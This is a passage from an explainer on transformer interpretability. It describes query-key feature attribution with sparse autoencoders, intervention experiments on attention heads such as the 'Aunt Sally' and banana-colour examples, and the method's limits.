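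The effects of the two kinds of patching aren't additive either. In the example, changing the weights lowers the output by 5.6 and changing the values lowers it by 3.4, but changing both lowers it by only 4.8. We therefore can't attribute a certain percentage of the difference to the pattern and the rest to the values.

### Tracing why a query matches a key

Kamath and colleagues developed query-key feature attribution to explain where attention patterns come from. A feature here is a direction in the model's vectors that tends to stand for one recognisable property, such as being the name of an aunt or uncle. The method has four steps:

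1. Train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to write each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features, plus a constant and an unexplained remainder.
2. Do this for the attending token and the attended token.
3. Multiply out the attention score so that each pair of features, one from each token, has its own contribution.
4. List the pairs in order of size.

If fᵢ are the active features at the attending token and gⱼ those at the attended token, each including its strength, the score before division by √d is

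score = Σᵢⱼ fᵢᵀ W_QᵀW_K gⱼ + terms with the constants and remainders

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads seem to combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where these heads computed their keys, leaving the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead.

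They had to change about 3 to 10% of the heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that when these patterns aren't frozen, later heads compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves.

The method also revealed heads that check a statement by matching. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another does so if they don't. Kamath and colleagues strengthened a feature for "red" and weakened one for "yellow" at the attending token, again only for the matching step. Attention to "banana" shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Both groups read from the same word, so the important information is which group attends to it.

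Feature attribution shows what raises or lowers each score, which helps explain the shape of a row. It doesn't test the operation, because it leaves out the values. Adding an intervention, as in the banana example, also gives evidence about the role.

The main limit of Kamath and colleagues' method is that it explains scores one token at a time, whereas softmax makes tokens compete for weight. A token can lose nearly all its weight because a competitor's score rises, even though the explanation of its own score stays the same. The researchers can inspect the competing scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. The features also leave part of each vector unexplained, and they miss position information that some models add during matching, because it isn't in the residual stream.

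A good explanation of individual examples can still miss a general rule. For the head that joins split years, attribution showed a match between "1" and the three digits after it, which suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then put different years into the same sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.
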